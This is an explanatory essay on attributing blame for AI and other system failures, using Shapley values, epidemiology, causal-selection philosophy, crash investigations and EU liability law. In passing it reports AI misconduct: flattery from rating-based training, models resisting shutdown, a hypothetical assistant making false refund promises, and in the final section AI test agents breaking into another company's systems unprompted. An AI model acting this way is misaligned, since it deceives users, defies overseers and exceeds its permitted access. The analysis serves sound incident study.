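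A proxy failure can also look almost entirely random. Suppose thumbs-up training raises the chance of a wrong promise from 2.2% to 6.2% in every conversation. The training has nearly tripled the failures, yet 94% of the resulting error counts as variance, because most reruns of a failed conversation would go well. The split between bias and variance describes the pattern of errors, so investigators have to find the cause by other means.

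The paper divides bias further:

bias = gap between behaviour and training objective + gap between training objective and intended goal

Proxy failure belongs to the second gap. The researchers believe that their tasks had no meaningful gap of that kind, so their results can't show how common proxy failure is. They expect it to become the main source of error where developers specify objectives badly, as more capable models reduce the other errors. The two gaps can also cancel each other out. If the ratings favour making too many promises, a weak assistant that makes fewer than they favour may behave about right. Better training will then expose the flaw in the ratings.

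Critics object mostly to the conclusions the paper draws from its measurements. In the forum post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM points out that a model with tiny errors can score as highly "incoherent" while pursuing its goals very effectively. He also considers the results on model size mixed at best. For the Gemma 3 models, incoherence fell as size increased in four of five groups of questions. In the paper's artificial optimisation task, the small models' consistent errors came from a lack of ability, so they are little evidence of wrong goals. A reply on the research team's behalf agrees that "coherence" caused confusion, suggests the more precise name "cross-sample error-consistency", and accepts that some of the writing overstated the implications for alignment.

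A commenter there defends the link to goals by arguing that a capable system with a wrong goal should fail in the same way each time, as the coin agent did. Inconsistent failures would then be some evidence against a wrong goal. This argument is reasonable for a goal that a system pursues whenever it can, but much weaker for a slight tilt towards pleasing customers, as the 94% figure shows.

*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* questions the comparison of shorter and longer attempts. A short argument may be able to make only one or two answers look plausible, while a long one can justify more. In that case, the inconsistency would come from the questions rather than from the models losing track of their reasoning.

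According to the post *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, "incoherence" covers three different faults. An agent may lose track of something it read earlier, fail to look for information it needs, or weigh its values wrongly. The post proposes repeating the key information just before the decision, then offering the agent a way to ask for more, and attributing any remaining failures to values. Nobody has reported running these tests. The first two would be useful, but the last step is diagnosis by elimination, and a failure that survives both repairs could come from both of the other faults at once, or from a bad tool, rather than from how the agent weighs its values.

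### Does "Goodhart" explain every failure?

After almost any failure, someone can find a measure that looked fine and blame Goodhart's law. Suppose a company tracks ten unrelated measures, each as likely to rise as to fall with an update. The chance that at least one rises is 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or 99.9%, so some measure will nearly always improve even when the update is bad. If someone chooses the proxy after seeing the scores, the explanation will fit almost any failure, so an engineer learns very little from it.

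Calling something a proxy failure rules out little unless the claim specifies a pattern that the behaviour should follow. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes one such pattern, over-optimisation, in which the goal improves and then gets worse while the proxy keeps rising. The tree-chopping agent doesn't fit this pattern, because its reward collapsed. Selecting on a proxy that differs from the goal only by independent, normally distributed noise doesn't fit either, because the goal keeps improving. The pattern is therefore narrower than Goodhart's law, and it excludes some real proxy failures because they do harm from the start.

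The claim that thumbs-up data made GPT-4o more flattering is specific but untested. If it is right, giving that data less weight would have reduced the flattery, which OpenAI could check. It is plausible that models resist shutdown because training rewarded finished tasks, but no one has tied this resistance to a measured reward. The rival explanation is that the instructions were ambiguous. If so, a clearer prompt should have raised compliance, and it did.

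Replacing the proxy is a test that is harder to pass by luck. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* retells an apocryphal story about a nail factory that made huge numbers of tiny, useless nails when its quota was set by number, then heavy, useless ones when the quota changed to weight. The shop could retrain a copy of its assistant to minimise the money paid in refunds, keeping everything else the same. If optimising a proxy causes the wrong promises, the copy should stop making them and begin to refuse customers who are owed a refund. If it keeps promising refunds at the old rate, the shop should look again at the policy document.

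## Dividing one outcome among interacting causes

Suppose the shop's manager accepts that the thumbs-up training, the out-of-date policy and the missing check all contributed to the wrong promises, and asks what percentage each was responsible for. The total to divide is the 60 extra wrong promises per 1,000 conversations that the three faults together produced in the factorial test.

The two engineers who each tested one fault at a time would rank the faults in opposite orders. The one who repaired each fault separately would attribute 70% of the 60 to the check, 67% to the training and 60% to the policy, for a total of 197%. The one who added each fault alone would attribute 20% to the policy, 5% to the training and none to the check, for a total of 25%. More data would not resolve the disagreement, because both engineers already have the true rates.

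### Why the shares can exceed 100%

Epidemiologists have the same problem with diseases. A cause's attributable fraction is the proportion of cases that would not have occurred without it, and the fractions for a disease's causes often add up to more than 100%. Rothman and Greenland explain why in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (2005), using a model Rothman developed in the 1970s. In this model, a sufficient cause is a minimal set of conditions that together inevitably produce the disease, and each condition is a component cause. A disease can have several sufficient causes, and a component can belong to more than one of them.

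In their invented example, the yearly rate of head and neck cancer per 100,000 people is 1 for those who neither smoke nor drink, 3 for those who only drink, 4 for those who only smoke and 12 for those who do both. Without smoking, the last group's rate would be 3, so smoking accounts for 9 of every 12 cases, or 75%. Without alcohol it would be 4, so alcohol accounts for 8 of the 12, or 67%. The two percentages add up to 142% because the cases that needed both smoking and alcohol are counted twice.

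The refund figures work the same way. In the simplest account that fits all eight rates, each extra promise needed one particular set of faults:

| Faults the promise needed | Extra promises per 1,000 | Times counted when adding up the repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Training only | 3 | 1 |
| Policy only | 12 | 1 |
| Missing check only | 0 | 1 |
| Training and policy | 3 | 2 |
| Training and missing check | 21 | 2 |
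| Policy and missing check | 8 | 2 |
| All three | 13 | 3 |

Removing the training prevents the 3 + 3 + 21 + 13 = 40 promises that needed it. Adding up the promises that each of the three repairs prevents counts 15 promises once, 32 twice and 13 three times, which gives 118, or 197% of the 60. The engineer who added faults one at a time saw only the 15 that needed one fault and missed the 45 that needed a combination.

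The percentages attributed to interacting causes can add up to more than 100, so subtracting one cause's percentage from 100 does not give the maximum for the others. Rothman and Greenland describe an unpublished paper from the 1970s in which scientists at the US National Institutes of Health attributed as much as 40% of cancer to exposures at work. Critics added up the percentages for smoking, diet, alcohol and so on, and objected that much less than 40% was left. Their argument works only if every case has a single cause. In the shop, the missing check accounts for 70%, and correcting the old policy would still prevent 60%.

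An attributable fraction can also leave out cases to which a cause contributed. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* discusses a distinction between excess cases, which would not have occurred without the exposure, and etiologic cases, in which the exposure contributed to the mechanism. If training led the assistant to make a promise to please a customer, but the old policy would have led it to make the same promise anyway, the promise is an etiologic case for the training but not an excess one.

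### How far the rates reveal the combinations

The table gives one possible account, but others fit the same rates. Pearce and Greenland (2023), in *On causal and preventive interdependence*, show this with a group of two people. One falls ill after either of two exposures, and the other only after both. Each exposure alone produces one case and the two together produce two, so the effects appear simply to add. The numbers would be the same if one person reacted only to the first exposure and the other only to the second, although neither would then need both exposures to fall ill.

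So the 3 extra promises listed under "training and policy" might be a net figure. With the check working, there could be 6 promises that needed both faults, offset by 3 that either fault alone would have caused.

The total for combinations is more certain, provided that none of the faults ever prevents a wrong promise. The training alone leads to a wrong promise in 3 extra conversations, and the policy alone does so in 12. If these are all different conversations, a single fault was enough for 15 of the 60 extra promises. If the 3 are among the 12, a single fault was enough for 12. So between 45 and 48 of the 60 needed at least two faults.

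### The Shapley value

Anyone who wants shares that add up to 100% has to decide how to divide those joint promises. The usual method comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley asked how the members of a group should divide what they earn together. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham point out in *The Shapley Value* that the group can't always pay each member whatever it would lose without them. If the group earns 1 when everyone takes part and nothing otherwise, every member is worth 1, and the group can't pay them all.

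Shapley's solution is to let the members join one at a time, record what each adds on joining, and average over every possible order. Three faults can join in six orders:

| Order of adding the faults | Training adds | Policy adds | Missing check adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, policy, check | 3 | 15 | 42 |
| Training, check, policy | 3 | 36 | 21 |
| Policy, training, check | 6 | 12 | 42 |
| Policy, check, training | 40 | 12 | 8 |
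| Check, training, policy | 24 | 36 | 0 |
| Check, policy, training | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| Average | 19.3 | 21.8 | 18.8 |

In each order, the three causes' contributions add up to the 60 extra promises, so their averages do too, apart from rounding. The shares are about 32% for the training, 36% for the policy and 31% for the missing check.

Splitting each joint effect equally among the faults involved gives the same result. For the training, that is

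3 + 3/2 + 21/2 + 13/3 = 19.3.

Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, lists the conditions, or axioms, that single out this method:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the total.
- Symmetry: two causes that add the same amount to every combination get equal shares.
- Null player: a cause that adds nothing to any combination gets nothing.
- Additivity: if the shop divides up wrong refund promises and wrong warranty promises separately, each fault's two shares add up to its share of both together.

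No other method satisfies all four. Young (1982), in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*, reached the same formula by replacing the null-player and additivity conditions with a requirement that a member's share not fall when its contributions to every combination stay the same or rise.

These conditions are reasonable for a fair division, but they don't describe how the assistant produced a promise. Removing either fault would have prevented the 21 promises that needed both the training and the missing check, and the test doesn't show that each fault contributed half. Another method is to divide each joint effect in proportion to what the faults do alone. The training would then get 27.2 of the 60, the policy 32.8 and the missing check none, even though repairing the missing check prevents the most promises. These shares also add up to 60, but the method breaks additivity.

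Real data leave just as much room for choice. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome*, consider a worker with lung cancer who had smoked and had also worked with asbestos. The risk was 0.12% with neither exposure, 0.95% with smoking alone, 0.67% with asbestos alone and 4.51% with both. If a sole active cause takes all the responsibility and two active causes take half each, smoking's average share is

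(4.51 + 0.95 − 0.67 − 0.12) ÷ (2 × 4.51) = 51.8%.

Asbestos gets 45.6%, and the remaining 2.7% goes to the risk present without either exposure. Each exposure's share is its Shapley value divided by the full rate.

Luo and colleagues then try other rules on the same four rates. A rule that puts more responsibility on the workplace gives asbestos 56% to 57%, while one that puts more on smoking gives smoking 61% to 62%. Another assigns 37% to background causes and less than a third to each exposure. An investigator who calls anything above 50% the primary cause could therefore name either exposure, or neither, by choosing the rule. Luo and colleagues leave others to decide how to choose one.

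The equal split also gives each cause half of the responsibility whether the outcome needed both causes or either one would have produced it. An engineer who reads "50% each" therefore can't tell whether one repair is enough or both are needed.

The result also depends on which conditions the investigator lists. Suppose the shop has never had a check, so nobody thinks of its absence as a fault. With the check missing throughout, the training adds 24 promises if it comes first and 40 if it comes second, an average of 32. The policy adds 20 or 36, an average of 28. The training now has the larger share, whereas the policy had it when the missing check was on the list, even though the assistant itself has not changed.

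### Attributing a hospital model's loss of accuracy

*Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) uses the Shapley value to explain why a model performs worse in a new place. Several things about the data may have changed at once, such as the ages of the patients or the way their vital signs vary with age. Each change corresponds to a fault in the refund case. To estimate performance when only some of the changes have happened, the method gives more weight to the original records that look like the new data.

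In one test, the researchers trained a model to predict deaths in intensive care using records from hospitals in the American Midwest, leaving out some older patients to create a known shift in age. They then simulated moving the model to hospitals in the South. Its error, measured by how far its predicted probabilities were from what happened, rose by 0.0366. The method attributed 0.0108 of this increase, or 29.5%, to the difference in age.

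The researchers then added older patients to the training data and retrained the model. This removed 36.6% of the drop in performance, somewhat more than age's 29.5% share. The two figures need not match, because a Shapley share averages a change's effect over combinations of changes, most of which never occurred, whereas the repair was made with all the other changes present and also produced a new model. The share was still useful because it identified a change worth addressing.

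The method requires knowledge of which variables influence which. In a simple example from the paper, a model's error rises by the same amount whether a shift spreads from the inputs to the outcomes or from the outcomes to the inputs. The correct attribution is opposite in the two cases, and data alone generally aren't enough to tell which case applies. For the hospital records, the researchers used an assumed causal diagram from earlier work.

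### The objection that interacting causes have no shares

Some critics think it is a mistake to divide an outcome among interacting causes at all. The geneticist Richard Lewontin made the best-known case against it in 1974, in an article later reprinted as Lewontin (2006), *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*. When two men both lay bricks for a wall, counting each man's bricks measures his contribution. When one man only prepares the mortar for the other, Lewontin thinks it absurd to measure their contributions by comparing the amounts of mortar and brick. He considers it even more absurd to say what proportions of a plant's height came from water and fertiliser.

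The philosopher Elliott Sober describes a case where the question does make sense. In *Apportioning causal responsibility* (2010), he asks whether a particle's acceleration is due more to gravity or to electricity. Physicists can answer this because one law gives the gravitational force and another gives the electrical force. But no law gives the height a plant's genes would produce without water or soil.

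The refund case contains both kinds of cause. The 15 promises that needed only one fault are like the bricks, and the shop can count them. The missing check is more like the mortar, since it adds nothing without another fault. Lewontin's objection seems right for the 45 promises that needed a combination of faults, because if a promise needed both the training and the missing check, no part of it came from the training alone.

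One reply is that the question may still make sense for a population. *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance* (2006) says it is widely accepted that neither genes nor environment deserves particular credit in a single case, but allows that one may be responsible for more of the variation across a population. Biologists usually measure this with analysis of variance, a statistical method that divides the variation among individuals into shares for each factor that varies.

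Lewontin answers that the result depends on which individuals are in the population. In an example from Rothman and Greenland, chickens develop yellow shanks only if they have certain genes and eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains will see only one strain develop yellow shanks and conclude that the trait is genetic. Another farmer, who keeps only that strain and feeds some of the birds white corn, will conclude that diet causes it. Similarly, if every branch of the shop had switched off its check, the missing check would explain none of the differences among branches, even though restoring it would lower the rate from 62 to 20 in a branch with all three faults.

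Northcott extends Lewontin's criticism of analysis of variance but still thinks that causal strength is measurable, and proposes a different measure. The objection doesn't rule out comparisons between specified situations. For example, restoring the check in the failing assistant prevents more wrong promises than correcting the policy does. This comparison doesn't require dividing each wrong promise between the two faults, and its result may not hold for an assistant with different faults.

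Another reply is that people sometimes have to divide a cost even when they can't divide the causation. Suppose the 60 extra promises cost the shop $50 each and the three teams responsible must share the $3,000 bill. Under the Shapley value, the training team would pay about $967, the policy team $1,092 and the team responsible for the missing check $942. The teams could accept these charges as fair without believing that they measure anything about the assistant. Juries that set percentages of fault face a similar task. But if the policy's 36% share appears in an engineering report, readers will expect correcting the policy to prevent 36% of the extra promises, when it would prevent 60%.

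### What to report in place of one percentage

Pearce and Greenland advise researchers to present the separate and joint effects of two exposures, so that readers can see the pattern for themselves. For the refund assistant, this means publishing all eight rates from the factorial test. An engineer will find them easier to use when they show what each repair would leave behind:

| Faults repaired | Wrong promises left per 1,000 |
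|---|---|
| None | 62 |
| Missing check | 20 |
| Training | 22 |
| Policy | 26 |
| Training and policy | 2 |
| Policy and missing check | 5 |
| Training and missing check | 14 |
| All three | 2 |

Restoring the check is the best single repair, but it is not part of the best pair. No set of percentages would have shown this. The shop might still choose to correct the policy and restore the check, because that leaves only 5 wrong promises and avoids retraining the model.

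Few investigators will be able to measure all eight rates. They can still report the rate with all the faults present, the rate after each repair they tested, and the combinations they didn't test. They should also say which conditions they treated as normal, since a check that never existed is easy to leave off the list of faults.

If the manager still insists on percentages, the report should state the rule used to calculate them and show how much they change under other rules. Under the rules tried here, the missing check's share of the extra promises ranges from 0% to 70%, the training's from 5% to 67% and the policy's from 20% to 60%. If the form has room for only one number, the most useful is how many wrong promises the planned repair would prevent.

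## Choosing which cause to call primary

Some incident forms have only one line for the primary cause, with no room for a table of repair results. Someone at the shop has to write "training", "policy" or "missing check" on that line. All three faults contributed, so showing that one of them was a cause isn't enough reason to choose it over the others. Philosophers call this the problem of causal selection.

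### The match and the oxygen

If someone drops a lit match in a barn and the barn burns down, people say the match caused the fire. The fire also needed oxygen, but hardly anyone mentions it, even though both pass the but-for test.

John Stuart Mill argued in the 1840s that this preference has no scientific basis. He thought the real cause was the whole set of conditions, and that people pick one of them in a "capricious manner". Jonathan Schaffer's 2003 entry on causation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Mill's argument won over most philosophers. They have since worked mainly with an "egalitarian" idea of causation, in which every necessary condition counts equally. *Causal selection and egalitarianism*, by Bebb and Beebee, gives the example of sending an email, where the causes include both the writer pressing "send" and the flow of electricity to the laptop.

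H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré, the legal scholars whose work led to the NESS test, disagreed with Mill. They pointed out that a lawyer, a historian and an ordinary person would all call something like a short circuit or a dropped cigarette the cause of a fire, and not the oxygen. If people chose capriciously, they would not agree so often. Hart and Honoré proposed that a cause, unlike a mere condition, is abnormal or is a free and deliberate human act. Oxygen can therefore be the cause of a fire in a factory that normally keeps oxygen out. Schaffer objects that "abnormal" is so vague that this view may differ from Mill's only in wording.

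Germund Hesslow gave a more precise answer in a 1988 essay, *The Problem of Causal Selection*. He argued that when we ask why something happened, we compare it with a case where it didn't, and we select as the cause whatever explains the difference. The lit match explains why the barn burned that day and not the day before. Drier hay may explain why it burned when another barn, where someone also dropped a lit match, did not. Oxygen was present in all of these cases, so it explains neither difference.

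Franklin-Hall, in *Explaining Causal Selection with Explanatory Causal Economy*, describes a similar idea from the philosopher Kenneth Waters. The cause of a fruit fly's red eyes may be a gene or the temperature, depending on which other flies biologists compare it with. In the same way, the two farmers reached different causes of their chickens' yellow shanks because they made different comparisons.

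This explains why Mill and his critics could both be partly right. The choice of primary cause looks capricious when people make different comparisons without saying so, but becomes predictable once they state those comparisons. An investigator who began by stating the outcome as a contrast has already narrowed the choice.

### How norms influence the choice

People often compare what happened with what they consider normal, without stating the comparison. Hitchcock and Knobe (2009), in *Cause and Norm*, discuss a story about a receptionist who keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them, but professors are supposed to buy their own. One morning an assistant and a professor each take a pen, and later the receptionist has none left to write down an important message. On a scale from 1 to 7, people's average agreement that the professor caused the problem was 5.2, compared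 with 2.8 for the assistant, although the problem would not have arisen unless both had taken a pen.

People show the same preference when there is nobody to blame, so blaming the professor probably doesn't explain it. Hitchcock and Knobe asked people about a machine that short-circuits when a black wire and a red wire touch the battery together. Only the black wire is supposed to touch it. Agreement that the red wire caused the short circuit averaged 4.9, compared with 2.7 for the black wire. The study had 3,422 participants, and the 327 who were philosophy professors or had doctorates in philosophy showed the same preference.

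Hitchcock and Knobe think the habit is useful because the abnormal factor is usually the best one to change. Getting professors to obey the rule would work on other days too, while stopping the assistant would inconvenience someone who did nothing wrong. Similarly, if Lauren forgets to oil a factory's machines, it is better to make sure she does it than to give the job to Jane, whose own work might suffer.

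They claim only that the habit generally points people towards good interventions. Woodward also finds a rationale for it in *What Explains Causal Selection?*, but notes that people sometimes select causes that they shouldn't if their aim is to find the best intervention. This mistake is easy to make with AI systems. If an assistant has never had a review step, the lack of one is normal, so few people will name it as a cause, even where adding one would prevent the most harm.

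Norms can also push the judgement the other way, as Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017) found in *Normality and actual causal strength*. In two experiments, each with 480 online workers in the United States, participants read one short story and rated how far they agreed that a particular person or event had caused the outcome. In one story, Billy and Suzy enter a room and set off a motion detector. The researchers varied whether Billy was supposed to be there and whether the detector needed one person or two to set it off. The second experiment used unlikely events instead of broken rules.

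| Experiment | Causes needed for the outcome | Average rating when the cause was abnormal | Average rating when it was normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken rules | Both | 5.61 | 3.37 |
| Broken rules | Either one | 3.25 | 4.18 |
| Unlikely events | Both | 5.58 | 4.58 |
| Unlikely events | Either one | 3.89 | 4.67 |

People rated the abnormal cause higher when the outcome needed both causes and lower when either was enough. Blame can't easily explain the lower rating, because Billy breaks a rule in both versions.

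Icard and colleagues had predicted this reversal from a formula. They suppose that people imagine the cause as sometimes present and sometimes absent, depending on how normal each is. When people imagine it absent, they ask whether the outcome would still have happened. When they imagine it present, they ask whether it would have been enough if other conditions had varied. For a cause C that needs a second cause A, this gives

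strength of C = 1 − P(C) + P(C) × P(A),

where P(C) and P(A) are numbers from 0 to 1 for how normal each cause is. If either cause is enough, the strength of C is simply P(C).

Suppose a false promise needed both the old policy and the missing check, and the shop's policy is out of date 10% of the time. If staff skip the check only 1% of the time, the missing check's strength is 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.991, and the old policy's is 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.01 = 0.901, so the missing check seems slightly more important. If staff skip the check 90% of the time, its strength falls to 0.19 and the policy's rises to 0.99. Both faults were necessary in each case, but the missing check seems less of a cause when skipping it is routine, even though it does the most harm over a year then.

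A written rule may counteract this effect. Icard and colleagues cite a study that reversed the usual behaviour in the pen story, so that assistants never took pens, although they were allowed to, and professors always did, although they weren't. People still tended to name the professor as the cause.

These experiments used very short stories, and the researchers excluded 110 of the 480 people in the second one for giving wrong answers to questions about what they had read. The results describe how people use the word "caused", which may not be how an investigator should use it. They are still a good reason to distrust a primary cause that seems obvious, since it may only be the most surprising fault on the list.

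Philosophers have tried to account for these judgements in formal theories. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013), for example, treats causation as a matter of degree. But normality doesn't affect every causal judgement. If Suzy's rock breaks a bottle just before Billy's would have, her rock is the cause, however often either of them throws rocks. Woodward cites unpublished experiments on simulated collisions that support this. So when a log shows which process deleted a database, the investigator doesn't need a theory of what is normal.

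### Six working rules

An investigator can use a stated rule instead of intuition to choose the primary cause. Six rules are in common use, and they lead to different answers about the refund assistant. Applying all six requires dates, so suppose the thumbs-up training happened in January, the shop changed its refund policy in March without updating the assistant's copy, and a manager switched off the check in May.

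| Rule for choosing the primary cause | Result for the wrong promises | Reason | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest effect if removed | Missing check | Restoring it prevents more than any other single repair | Choosing one repair |
| Largest effect alone | Old policy | It does the most damage to an otherwise sound assistant | Warning other companies |
| Earliest departure from the norm | Training or old policy | Depends on whether the training broke a norm | Blame |
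| Last chance to prevent | Missing check | It was the last safeguard before the customer | Blame, emergency protection |
| Most likely to recur | Training | Its effect stays in the model after the shop corrects the other two | Prediction |
| Cheapest to fix | Old policy | Replacing a document takes minutes | Choosing the first repair |

The removal rule assumes that the other faults stay in place, so it suits a shop that has to act today. The separate-effects rule suits a company that wants to know how dangerous an old document would be in its otherwise sound assistant.

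The "earliest departure from the norm" depends on whose norm applies. Training on customer ratings is common, so if the shop had no rule against it, the first departure was the failure to update the policy in March. If the shop's guidelines required checking that high ratings went with correct answers before training on them, the first departure was skipping that check in January.

Courts once gave heavy weight to who had the last chance to prevent harm. In *Davies v Mann*, an English case from 1842, a man left his donkey on a road with its forefeet tied, and a wagon ran it over. The court held the wagon's driver liable, despite the owner's carelessness, because the driver could have avoided the accident by taking ordinary care. Most US states now divide fault by percentage instead. The last-chance rule is reasonable when the last person had a real opportunity to act. A reviewer who has to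 approve 300 replies an hour is formally the last safeguard, but has little real opportunity to catch a mistake in the twelve seconds available for each reply.

A fault can also come back after a repair. If the shop changes its refund policy four times a year and forgets to update the assistant one time in four, the chance of at least one lapse in a year is 1 − 0.75⁴, or 68%. Replacing the document corrects only the current lapse. If the aim is to predict future failures, the primary cause may therefore be that nobody has the job of updating the document.

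The cheapest repair is often the right place to start but not the right place to stop. Suppose the shop has 120,000 conversations a year and each wrong promise costs it $50. Replacing the policy costs $300, staffing the check costs $48,000 a year, and retraining the model costs $60,000. Using the rates from the factorial test, the costs in the first year are:

| Faults repaired | Cost of repairs | Cost of remaining wrong promises | Total |
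|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $372,000 | $372,000 |
| Missing check | $48,000 | $120,000 | $168,000 |
| Policy | $300 | $156,000 | $156,300 |
| Policy and missing check | $48,300 | $30,000 | $78,300 |
| Policy and training | $60,300 | $12,000 | $72,300 |
| All three | $108,300 | $12,000 | $120,300 |

The cheapest plan leaves the check switched off, although two of the six rules make the missing check the primary cause. A shop that repaired only its "primary cause" under either of those rules would spend more than twice as much as necessary. (The figures ignore other mistakes that the check might catch, which could justify keeping it.)

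The cost of preventing a harm can also affect who is blamed for it. Hitchcock and Knobe mention a proposal by the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), to treat whoever could have avoided the harm most cheaply as its cause. Making that party pay gives it a reason to take the precaution next time. Under this rule, the shop would probably be responsible for the refund promise, because replacing the policy would have cost it far less than retraining the model would have cost its supplier. But it is fair to blame the shop on this basis only if it knew, or should have known, that the precaution was needed.

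### The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, adopted its report in November 2019.

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path. When it detected the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact, it delayed hard braking for a second, because Uber had designed it to avoid reacting to false alarms. Uber had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking. The safety operator in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary, but she had been looking at her phone.

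US law requires the NTSB to establish the "cause or probable cause" of the accidents it investigates, so it had to choose. It said the probable cause was that the operator, distracted by her phone, failed to monitor the road and the driving system. It found that Uber had contributed by assessing risks inadequately, supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. The NTSB attributed all three failures to Uber's inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors were that Herzberg, who was impaired by drugs, had crossed outside a crosswalk, and that Arizona had not sufficiently supervised the testing of automated vehicles.

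The operator had the last chance to prevent the crash and was breaking a clear norm, so two of the rules support the NTSB's choice. The rule about removal also strongly supports calling Uber's decisions primary. In Volvo's simulations, the braking system that Uber had disabled avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the event. The NTSB's statement of probable cause doesn't mention that system or the software's failure to recognise a pedestrian, although the report discusses both.

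The NTSB used a different rule for its recommendations than for its statement of probable cause, which focused on phone use. It addressed the recommendations to the federal road safety regulator, the State of Arizona, an association of motor vehicle administrators and Uber, all of which could change how companies test such cars.

Blame was a separate matter. Federal law bars lawyers from using NTSB reports as evidence in suits for damages. In 2019, a county prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

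### Benavides v. Tesla

A jury can divide responsibility without naming a primary cause. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a T-junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

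Tesla argued that McGee alone was at fault, because he was speeding and had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's speed control. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for and had given them too much confidence in it. On August 1, 2025, a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla.

The jury put the compensatory damages at $129 million. Under Florida law a defendant generally pays only its own percentage, so Tesla owed 33% of that, or about $42.6 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, which brought its total to about $243 million. McGee had settled with the plaintiffs separately. In February 2026, the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial.

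McGee was the primary cause if that means the party with the largest percentage. But Tesla owes nearly twice the full compensatory award because it must also pay punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. Like the percentages in the refund case, the jury's figures don't show what would have prevented the crash.

### The EU's new liability rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026, and EU countries must write it into national law by that date. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but the directive makes some of this easier to prove.

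A court must presume the causal link if the product was defective and the damage is of a kind that typically results from that defect. It must also presume the defect, the causal link or both if the person suing has shown them to be likely but would find them excessively difficult to prove, especially because of technical or scientific complexity, even after the company has disclosed its evidence. The directive's introductory text adds that someone suing over an AI system doesn't have to explain how the system's characteristics make the causal link hard to prove. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

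The directive also removes the need to rank certain causes. If a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage, the company's liability to the injured person stays the same. For example, if a hacker exploits a security flaw in a company's software, the company can't reduce what it owes by blaming the hacker, though it may be able to recover money from the hacker afterwards. But a court can reduce the award if the injured person was partly at fault.

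Under a rule like this, if the car was defective, the injured parties in the Tesla case could have claimed the whole $129 million in compensation from Tesla, which would then have had to pursue McGee for his share. The facts and the contributing causes would have been the same, but the company would have borne the risk that the driver couldn't pay.

The shop's customer could not use the directive, because it doesn't cover purely financial losses such as an unpaid refund. But it covers the destruction of personal data, so someone might have a claim if an AI assistant deleted their family photos.

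### The dispute over root causes

Richard Cook and John Allspaw object to choosing a primary cause at all. In *How Complex Systems Fail*, Cook calls it "fundamentally wrong" to attribute an accident to a root cause, and thinks people do it out of a social need to blame something specific. Allspaw argues in his Kitchen Soap post that looking for the root cause of a failure is like looking for the root cause of a success. Few people would attribute a website's good year to one component. He suspects that managers want a quick answer and perhaps someone to punish, while engineers want an uncomfortable inquiry to end.

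Allspaw's readers tested his view on Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. One reader listed eight steps towards the crash, including bad weather, a frozen speed sensor and the autopilot disconnecting. Another replied that the root cause was the last step, when the pilots held the nose up during a stall, because pilots with enough altitude can recover from a stall by lowering the nose.

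The reader was applying the last-chance rule, and may have been right that lowering the nose in time would have saved the plane. Allspaw answered that the pilots had some reason for climbing, and that preventing similar accidents depends on finding it. His answer is more useful for repair, because an airline can't do much with "the pilots should have done the opposite" until it knows whether training, confusing instruments or something else led them to climb.

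The best defence of root causes in the same discussion comes from Bill Wilson, who started his career in the nuclear power industry. In his first big investigation, of a software failure, he found a single root cause. The supplier had focused its tests so heavily on preventing unintended changes that it didn't check whether the intended changes worked. The same weakness had caused trouble several times in the previous two years. A weakness that lets many different faults through is a good candidate for the first repair, and "root cause" is a reasonable name for it. Wilson's example doesn't refute Cook, though, since each failure presumably also needed a faulty change for the tests to miss.

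A more general reply to Cook is that people have to act, but the shop can choose what to repair first, and a judge can decide who pays, without claiming that one cause contributed more than the others. Under the EU directive, for example, a court can make a company pay in full without deciding whether the defect mattered more than the hacker.

Cook's objection is therefore strongest against reports that present the first thing to fix as the reason the failure happened. Allspaw's practical worry also remains, because people may stop looking for other causes once a report names a primary one. Investigators can reduce that risk by listing all the contributing causes before choosing one, and by stating the purpose of the choice and the rule used to make it. If the shop's form allows only one line, the entry could read: "Primary cause for immediate repair: out-of-date refund policy, because it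 is the cheapest to correct. The thumbs-up training and the missing check also contributed."

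## A worked attribution: the OpenAI agents' intrusion into Hugging Face in July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to. OpenAI and a team of outside researchers have each published a long account of the incident, so the evidence is unusually good. But the accounts differ on what the agents were trying to find.

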